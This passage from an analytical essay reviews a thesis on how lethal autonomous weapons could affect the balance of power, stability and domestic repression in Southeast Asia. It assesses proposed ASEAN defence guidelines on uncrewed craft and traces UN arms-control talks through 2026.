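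Because nearly all of these benefits come from surveillance and most of the dangers come from armed machines, a government could get much of the benefit and avoid much of the danger by buying unarmed craft. But it would have to convince its neighbours that the craft would stay unarmed.

### The levelling effect

In earlier military revolutions, small states were generally left to choose a protector. Wyatt repeats Horowitz's example of Belgium in 1940, which would have lost to Germany even if it had responded perfectly to the new way of fighting. A small state could join a great power's coalition, but its own interests then came second. In Southeast Asia, the United States has been the main guarantor of security, while China dominates trade.

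Wyatt thinks autonomous weapons could loosen this arrangement because smaller states can afford at least some of them, which he calls the "levelling effect". A middle power only has to make coercion more trouble than it is worth to China or the United States; it does not have to be able to defeat them. If Singapore could do that by itself, American protection would be less valuable to it, and it could more easily refuse to take sides. If enough states did the same, the contest between two camps would become multipolar, and regional powers would make more of their own decisions.

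Wyatt's main example is a Singaporean threat to China's sea trade. Singapore could use swarms of cheap armed submarines, or mines that attack only Chinese naval vessels. It could also delay customs approvals, refuse to protect Chinese-flagged ships from pirates, or give the United States data on Chinese naval movements. Only the submarines and mines test the levelling effect. Delaying customs approvals doesn't require autonomous weapons, and giving the United States data would do little to make Singapore independent of it.

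Even those would have to frighten China in advance, and Wyatt's account of deterrence suggests why this is difficult. A navy can display an aircraft carrier by sailing it past a rival, but the important part of an autonomous weapon is its software. To prove what the weapon can do, a state has to use it or reveal its code, and revealing the code makes the weapon easier to copy or hack. Wyatt raises this as a problem for the United States and China. It is probably worse for Singapore, which has less other military strength to rely on if China doubts its claims.

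The great powers will have autonomous weapons too. In 2018 the US Department of Defense spent $9.6 billion on research and development of uncrewed technology, more than Indonesia's defence budget. Ngô expects ASEAN's militaries to stay behind the stronger powers for years, and to import foreign ideas about when to use force along with the hardware, software and training. Wyatt's argument can hold despite a large gap in quality, because a state that only wants to inflict heavy losses on an attacker does not need equally good weapons. The argument is harder to defend if the weapons come from the attacker or the attacker's rival.

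Wyatt thinks China is unlikely to use military force to extract a concession from an ASEAN member, but has shown itself willing to use its economic power. An armed submarine can do little about exports lost that way. This is also a more basic limit on the levelling effect, which would give Singapore and Indonesia some protection against blockade or attack, but much less against the economic pressure they are more likely to face.

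### The fate of Melos

Wyatt explains the levelling effect with the story behind his book's subtitle. In 416 BC, during its long war with Sparta, Athens sent an expedition to the small island of Melos and demanded that it submit. In the dialogue Thucydides wrote for the two sides, the Athenians tell the Melians that the strong do what they can and the weak have to accept it. Realist scholars often read this as a plain description of international politics. The Melians refused, and the Athenians besieged them.

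Wyatt prefers a postcolonial reading, in which the story is about how much trouble a small state can cause. He wrongly writes that the siege of Melos "eventually reached a stalemate" and that the Athenians "eventually sought terms". In Richard Crawley's translation of Thucydides's *History of the Peloponnesian War* (1914), the Melians twice captured parts of the Athenian lines, but Athens sent reinforcements, someone inside the city betrayed it, and the Melians surrendered unconditionally. The Athenians killed the grown men they captured, sold the women and children into slavery and sent 500 colonists to live on the island.

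Wyatt's source does not support him either. Barkawi and Laffey (2006), in *The postcolonial moment in security studies*, write that Melos surrendered after a long siege that ended in treachery. Their more modest claim is that the island was hard to conquer and that Athens lost men and money in the process. An earlier Athenian expedition had only devastated the island's farmland, because capturing the city was not worth the strain.

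The argument about autonomous weapons does not depend on the analogy, since the prospect of heavier losses can deter an attacker whatever happened at Melos. But the true story is a warning about how heavy those losses may need to be. Barkawi and Laffey explain that Athens wanted to maintain its prestige and feared that an independent Melos would weaken its control over other cities. A great power with similar fears might accept losses that seem out of proportion to a small state's value. Some Melians survived, and *Athens and Melos* recounts that they formed a community on the island again after the Athenian colonists were expelled in 404 BC. Even this recovery depended on another great power, since Sparta had by then defeated Athens.

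### More independence, less stability

Wyatt predicts that lethal autonomous weapons will make middle powers more independent and the region less stable. Greater independence can reduce stability because a state that no longer needs its protector's help has less reason to follow its advice. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union kept close control of their nuclear weapons, even those they stationed with allies. That made it harder for a smaller state to start a nuclear war unexpectedly. Neither China nor the United States could control autonomous weapons as tightly.

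The number of possible confrontations would also grow. The United States and China are only one of the 66 pairs that can be formed from those two powers and the ten states that belonged to ASEAN when Wyatt wrote. Most of those pairs have no serious quarrel, so the count greatly overstates the danger. But the habits that the United States and China develop for managing their own crises would not cover a clash between, say, Indonesia and Malaysia.

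However, instability may eventually reduce the states' independence. If Indonesia and Singapore frightened each other badly enough, each would have a reason to seek a great power's protection, and would lose some of the independence the weapons had given it. Wyatt does not work through this possibility. His prediction is more plausible for the first years after the weapons spread than for the long term.

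Wyatt's overall verdict also softens during the chapter. Early on, he argues that without action by the region, the spread of these weapons "will negatively impact security and stability". By the end, he considers the implications significant but "not necessarily totally negative". The two statements are compatible because the first applies only if the region doesn't act, and the patrol benefits explain some of the change. But he never weighs the benefits against the dangers, so it is unclear how much harm he expects overall.

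### Power inside a country

Southeast Asian governments often use their armed forces at home. Wyatt's *A Southeast Asian perspective on the impact of increasingly Autonomous systems* (2021), published in the journal Defence Studies, examines how autonomous weapons could affect policing, border security, surveillance and repression. According to the summary in the Australian Army Research Centre's *Our Region* (2021), he argues that militaries with long-standing domestic roles should be expected to use autonomous weapons in those roles once they have them. The attractions are much the same as in war: the weapons save money, keep officers out of danger and can watch people for long periods.

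Wyatt found little evidence that law enforcement agencies had used autonomous systems. But they had used remote-operated ones, and governments in the region had passed laws allowing wider use. He thought autonomous weapons would eventually follow.

Autonomous weapons can change the balance of power between a government and its citizens without killing anyone. NISEA's *AI Emerging Tech and LAWS Perspectives in Asia* (2021), a report from a Southeast Asian civil-society group, points out that the threat of force can be enough to deter people. A crowd may stay away from a square if it knows armed drones are overhead. Autonomy could also remove a check on repression, since soldiers may refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

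This danger depends less on advanced technology than the others do. Even the weapons in RUSI's homemade class could threaten protesters and villagers, who have no air defences, so the cheapest weapons could matter most inside a country. Armed groups can use them too, and Wyatt expects the levelling effect to reach these groups as well as small states. Commercial drones had already given them new ways to attack when he wrote the thesis.

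### Drones in the region's recent wars

Myanmar's civil war offers some support for that expectation. After the 2021 coup, resistance forces and ethnic armed groups turned commercial drones into small bombers and used them against an army with jets and artillery. The army then expanded its own drone force, which fits Wyatt's view that a lead in this technology is short-lived but also shows how a richer opponent can catch up with a poorer one. The drones were mostly operated remotely by people who chose the targets. They are a precursor to autonomous weapons, so the war is only indirect evidence of what autonomous weapons would do.

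The 2025 fighting between Cambodia and Thailand is closer to the war between neighbours that Wyatt feared. Armed drones did damage there too, and Liu (2025), in *Southeast Asia Can't Afford to Sit Out the "Killer Robots" Debate*, treats such drones as a forerunner of LAWS. But the two countries were fighting over a long-disputed border, and no machine error is known to have started the conflict. Ngô, writing after a ceasefire that year, treats an autonomous version of the conflict as a future possibility, asking readers to imagine the next round with loitering munitions and ground robots. The fighting shows that two ASEAN members will use armed drones against each other, but it is not yet clear whether autonomy would have made the war more likely or harder to stop.

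## What rules does Wyatt propose for the region?

Wyatt wants ASEAN's defence ministers to agree on voluntary guidelines for uncrewed and autonomous military machines. The guidelines would define the machines and set out how one country's forces should act when they meet another's. He sees them as an interim measure while governments negotiate something more complete at the United Nations. He opposes banning autonomous weapons before anyone has finished developing them.

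### Why he opposes a ban

Wyatt's main objection to a ban is that it would come too late to work, because dozens of governments, companies and research groups are developing the technology behind autonomous weapons, and much of it also has civilian uses. He also objects that a ban assumes the weapons have no benefits, such as helping to fight transnational crime.

Wyatt doubts that effective worldwide rules will come soon. A leading state can sometimes impose rules while it is still far ahead. The United States could have done this with drones in the early 2000s, but it made no serious attempt until 2015 and 2016. By then it no longer dominated production, and its efforts only partly succeeded. They also unintentionally gave more influence over the norms to China and Israel, which had come to dominate the market.

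Governments can also negotiate rules through an international body. They have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and booby traps. When Wyatt wrote, about five years of talks had brought them little closer to agreeing on how to regulate autonomous weapons.

He still wants rules of some kind, because the region has no settled way to respond when one state destroys another's drone.

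### The case for a treaty

Supporters of a binding treaty include the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations. They argue that machines should not decide whom to kill, and that it is hard to hold anyone responsible when a machine kills unlawfully.

A treaty could be much narrower than a ban on all autonomy. Since 2021 the Red Cross has recommended prohibiting only autonomous weapons that target people or have effects their users cannot adequately predict. It would restrict the rest, for example by limiting where and for how long they can operate.

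Wyatt's point about civilian technology is a weak objection to a treaty like this, which would not restrict navigation software or laser scanners. The CCW's members set a precedent in 1995, when they banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had brought them into general use. Lasers stayed legal for everything else, including surgery and aiming bombs. His point about benefits is also weak, because unarmed patrol craft could provide most of them.

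Waiting is also risky. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Pope Leo XIV and many humanitarian groups want governments to act before the weapons become too common to regulate easily. Wyatt's history of the drone supports their view, since the United States lost its chance to set the rules by waiting until other countries were selling drones too.

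Wyatt's best reply is that a ban would be hard to verify. The same drone could be legal or illegal depending on its software and on whether anyone is supervising it, and neighbours cannot easily check either. A government that suspected a rival of cheating might then cheat as well. This would weaken a treaty, but a ban can still discourage arms makers from selling a weapon openly, and most Southeast Asian states would have to buy theirs. Guidelines on encounters largely avoid the verification problem, because a ship's crew can tell whether a drone answers a radio call without knowing anything about its code.

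A region can have both guidelines and a treaty. Liu, in her commentary for the Singaporean research school RSIS, argues that non-binding measures may shape how states behave and make binding ones easier to adopt later. But governments might treat the guidelines as a reason not to pursue a treaty.

### Which forum should write the rules?

ASEAN leads four forums that could draft the guidelines, and Wyatt chooses between them mainly by their membership. The East Asia Summit brings together the leaders of ASEAN's members and of Australia, China, India, Japan, New Zealand, Russia, South Korea and the United States. He expects the same disagreements there as in the UN talks. The summit is also designed for meetings between leaders and is poorly suited to detailed defence work.

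The ASEAN Regional Forum has 27 members, including China and the United States. It has been useful for humanitarian aid and efforts against the illegal trade in small arms, but it avoids subjects its members find sensitive and has a reputation as a "talk shop".

Wyatt proposes a new expert working group under the ASEAN Defence Ministers' Meeting (ADMM), to which only ASEAN members belong. The ADMM directly links the militaries that would use the weapons, and its main purpose is to build trust and practical cooperation between them. An extended version, ADMM-Plus, adds the same eight outside powers as the East Asia Summit. It organises joint exercises and has expert working groups on subjects such as maritime security, but Wyatt thinks the Americans or the Chinese could delay the drafting there.

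Wyatt cites as a precedent the ADMM's then-recent agreement to set up an expert working group on cybersecurity. This precedent is weaker than it looks, because a joint statement by ADMM-Plus (2025) lists that group among its own seven, so the outside powers take part in it. The ADMM's 2019 maritime guidelines are a better precedent because they call for an ad hoc working group of defence officials from ASEAN states alone.

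Excluding China from the negotiations would not remove its influence. ASEAN works by consensus, and Wyatt recalls that its members failed to issue a joint statement in 2012, which many observers saw as a sign that China could block collective action through individual members. He thinks guidelines are easier to agree on than law, partly because states would not have to defend them in public. That seems plausible for guidelines about encounters between ASEAN members, which would do little harm to China's interests. But such guidelines would not cover Chinese ships and drones, which are among the most likely to be involved in a clash in the South China Sea.

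### The guidelines he would build on

Wyatt uses two sets of ADMM guidelines as models. The ministers adopted one in 2018 for encounters between military aircraft, and the other in July 2019 for encounters between naval ships and aircraft. Both are voluntary and create no new legal obligations. They use definitions and procedures from existing agreements, such as the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Both apply only on the high seas, which Wyatt reads as a concession to states worried about their sovereignty.

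Much of the advice is concrete. Pilots should communicate actively, avoid simulated attacks near other military aircraft, and refrain from "uncivil language or unfriendly physical gestures". A naval ship should identify itself when another member's ship asks it to. The documents are only seven and six pages long. Wyatt finds the lack of detail on some points discouraging, but he thinks a similar level of agreement on autonomous machines would be a significant step.

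Both sets of guidelines already cover uncrewed aircraft, although Wyatt gives this little emphasis. A footnote to the air guidelines includes them among military aircraft, and the maritime guidelines include naval drones. The ministers would therefore have existing rules to build on.

The air guidelines were written for human pilots. Under them, the aircraft's commander is responsible for judging whether another aircraft is a threat, and pilots should consider how others might misread their actions. A remote operator can do both, but an unsupervised machine has no one to do either, so new guidelines would have to specify what its designers should build in.

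The maritime guidelines also may not cover uncrewed boats, because they use the law of the sea convention's definition of a warship, which requires a crew. An uncrewed boat might still count as a naval auxiliary, but the ministers would do better to include uncrewed boats explicitly.

The restriction to the high seas is a bigger problem. Under the convention, the high seas begin beyond countries' exclusive economic zones, which can extend 200 nautical miles from the coast. Southeast Asian coasts are so close together that much of the region's sea falls inside some country's zone, where the guidelines, read strictly, do not apply. They also would not have applied to the 2025 fighting between Cambodia and Thailand, which was over a land border.

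### Technology in return for restraint

Wyatt thinks governments would give up some freedom of action if they got something in return. He suggests combining the guidelines with a scheme to share technology and exchange personnel. Indonesia, Vietnam and Malaysia would find this attractive because they want to modernise their forces. Working together on the machines would also help their militaries trust each other.

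Wyatt concedes that the offer would appeal less to Singapore. That is a serious difficulty, because Singapore has some of the most useful technology to share and depends on a technological edge for its security. A sharing scheme could also speed up the spread of the weapons that the guidelines are supposed to make safer. Limiting the scheme to unarmed patrol craft would reduce both problems. Singapore would give away less of its edge, and its neighbours would still get help against piracy and smuggling.

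### A drone shot down over disputed waters

Wyatt's example of Singapore shooting down an Indonesian drone could happen over waters both countries claim. If both navies followed the 2019 guidelines, the Singaporean ship's captain would first ask the drone's operator to identify it, and the operator would reply. If the captain still saw the drone as a challenge, he would warn the operator and give the drone a chance to leave.

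After a shoot-down, both navies would avoid anything that might escalate the situation. The Singaporeans would not salvage the wreckage without Indonesia's explicit consent, which matters because the drone's software may be its most valuable part. The two defence ministers could talk over ASEAN's existing hotline.

Wyatt wants the region to have a common view of how to respond to uncrewed machines. He does not draft rules for when a drone fails to reply or is lost, but new guidelines could include them. A drone may fail to reply because its operator has lost the radio link or because it is flying without one. The ministers could agree that every uncrewed aircraft must broadcast its nationality, that its owner must keep an officer on call, and that a failure to reply is not in itself a hostile act. They could also agree that a government that loses an uncrewed craft will use the hotline before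 it sends forces.

The guidelines would leave the more contentious questions open. The 2019 guidelines do not affect any state's position in a maritime dispute, so guidelines on the same model could not settle whose waters these were. Either government could also say the guidelines did not apply because the incident took place in its own waters and not on the high seas. If Singapore took that view, it might feel free to collect the wreckage and study the software. Neither set of guidelines provides for compensation or a joint investigation into what the drone was doing.

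Governments can sometimes settle these incidents without guidelines. In December 2016 China seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea and agreed to return it within days. Agreed procedures would help most in preventing mistakes, such as a captain firing at a drone because nobody answered his call, and would do much less to stop a government that had decided to shoot.

### What ASEAN has agreed since

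ASEAN's defence ministers have not adopted Wyatt's proposal. The closest they have come is a joint statement on AI in defence, which ASEAN (2025) published after they met in Penang in February 2025. They name several of the dangers Wyatt described, including an arms race, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict. They recognise the need for safeguards relating to human judgement and control over the use of force, and commit to ensuring that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines". They also promise to promote cooperation, including technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms", which resembles Wyatt's incentive but leaves each state free to refuse.

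The statement does not define an autonomous weapon or set out a procedure for encounters between two uncrewed craft. It also encourages the ADMM-Plus working groups to take up AI, so some of the work may go to the forum that Wyatt wanted to avoid. That October, Malaysia's defence minister announced a joint statement with a nearly identical title, one of 25 initiatives for the year's meetings, according to The Star's *ADMM adopts Asean observer team, disaster protocol and AI defence statement* (2025). He said AI "must enhance security, not create new risks", a commitment too general to guide a naval officer who encounters a silent drone.

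Ngô has since called for an ASEAN agreement on lethal AI. Liu instead wants more of the region's states to join the UN talks, where their views remain unclear.

### Southeast Asia and the UN talks

Neither Indonesia nor Singapore belonged to the CCW when Wyatt wrote. Singapore joined in 2023. Liu reported for RSIS that, by December 2025, the only other ASEAN members that were full parties were Cambodia, Laos and the Philippines. Vietnam had signed the convention but not ratified it. Indonesia had still not joined, so it had no vote in the expert group on autonomous weapons.

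The most active members disagree about what to do next. The Philippines supports a binding instrument, but it did not join a Brazilian statement in September 2025 that called for negotiations on one. Liu suggests the Philippines may have objected to the wording or run out of time to consult its capital. Thailand, which is only an observer, did join a call for negotiations. Singapore joined Australia, Britain, Canada and others in a statement that discussed next steps but did not call for negotiations.

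These states also have or want different weapons that a definition might cover. The UN expert group's working definition, as of May 2025, covers systems that can select and engage a target "without intervention by a human user". On Liu's reading, it could include the Palma anti-missile guns on Vietnamese frigates and the loitering munitions that interest Indonesia and Malaysia. Wyatt's definition excludes weapons that a human supervises, so it might exclude the guns. States might therefore have to bargain even over the shared definition he wants, although they should accept a broad definition more easily in voluntary guidelines than in a treaty that could outlaw their equipment.

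Support for international controls was broad by late 2026. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, as Løvold reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). Midway through the CCW's review conference in Geneva the following month, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

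On 21 November 2026, governments at the conference agreed to start developing international rules, with two years to draw them up. They did not set a mandate for a treaty and left the rules' legal force undecided. ABC News reported that activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

Magnus Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text weakened during the last night. At about two in the morning, the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions. Løvold writes for Lex International, which wants a treaty, but ABC News also reports that the CCW's consensus rule lets any country block an agreement.

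The outcome supports Wyatt's doubts about the CCW and his preference for a forum without the great powers. Løvold concludes instead that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW, as governments did with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Wyatt's chapter on regulation does not consider this route. The United States and Russia would probably not join such a treaty, but Wyatt's guidelines would not bind them either. A treaty could also apply on land and in disputed waters.

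Singapore is now in a good position to try the regional route. It became chair of the ADMM on 29 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore takes over ASEAN defence meetings chairmanship from the Philippines* (2026), and it also chaired the ADMM in 2018, when the ministers adopted the air guidelines. It would need all eleven members to agree. The ADMM gives Indonesia an equal say in the rules, which it does not have in Geneva while it stays outside the CCW.
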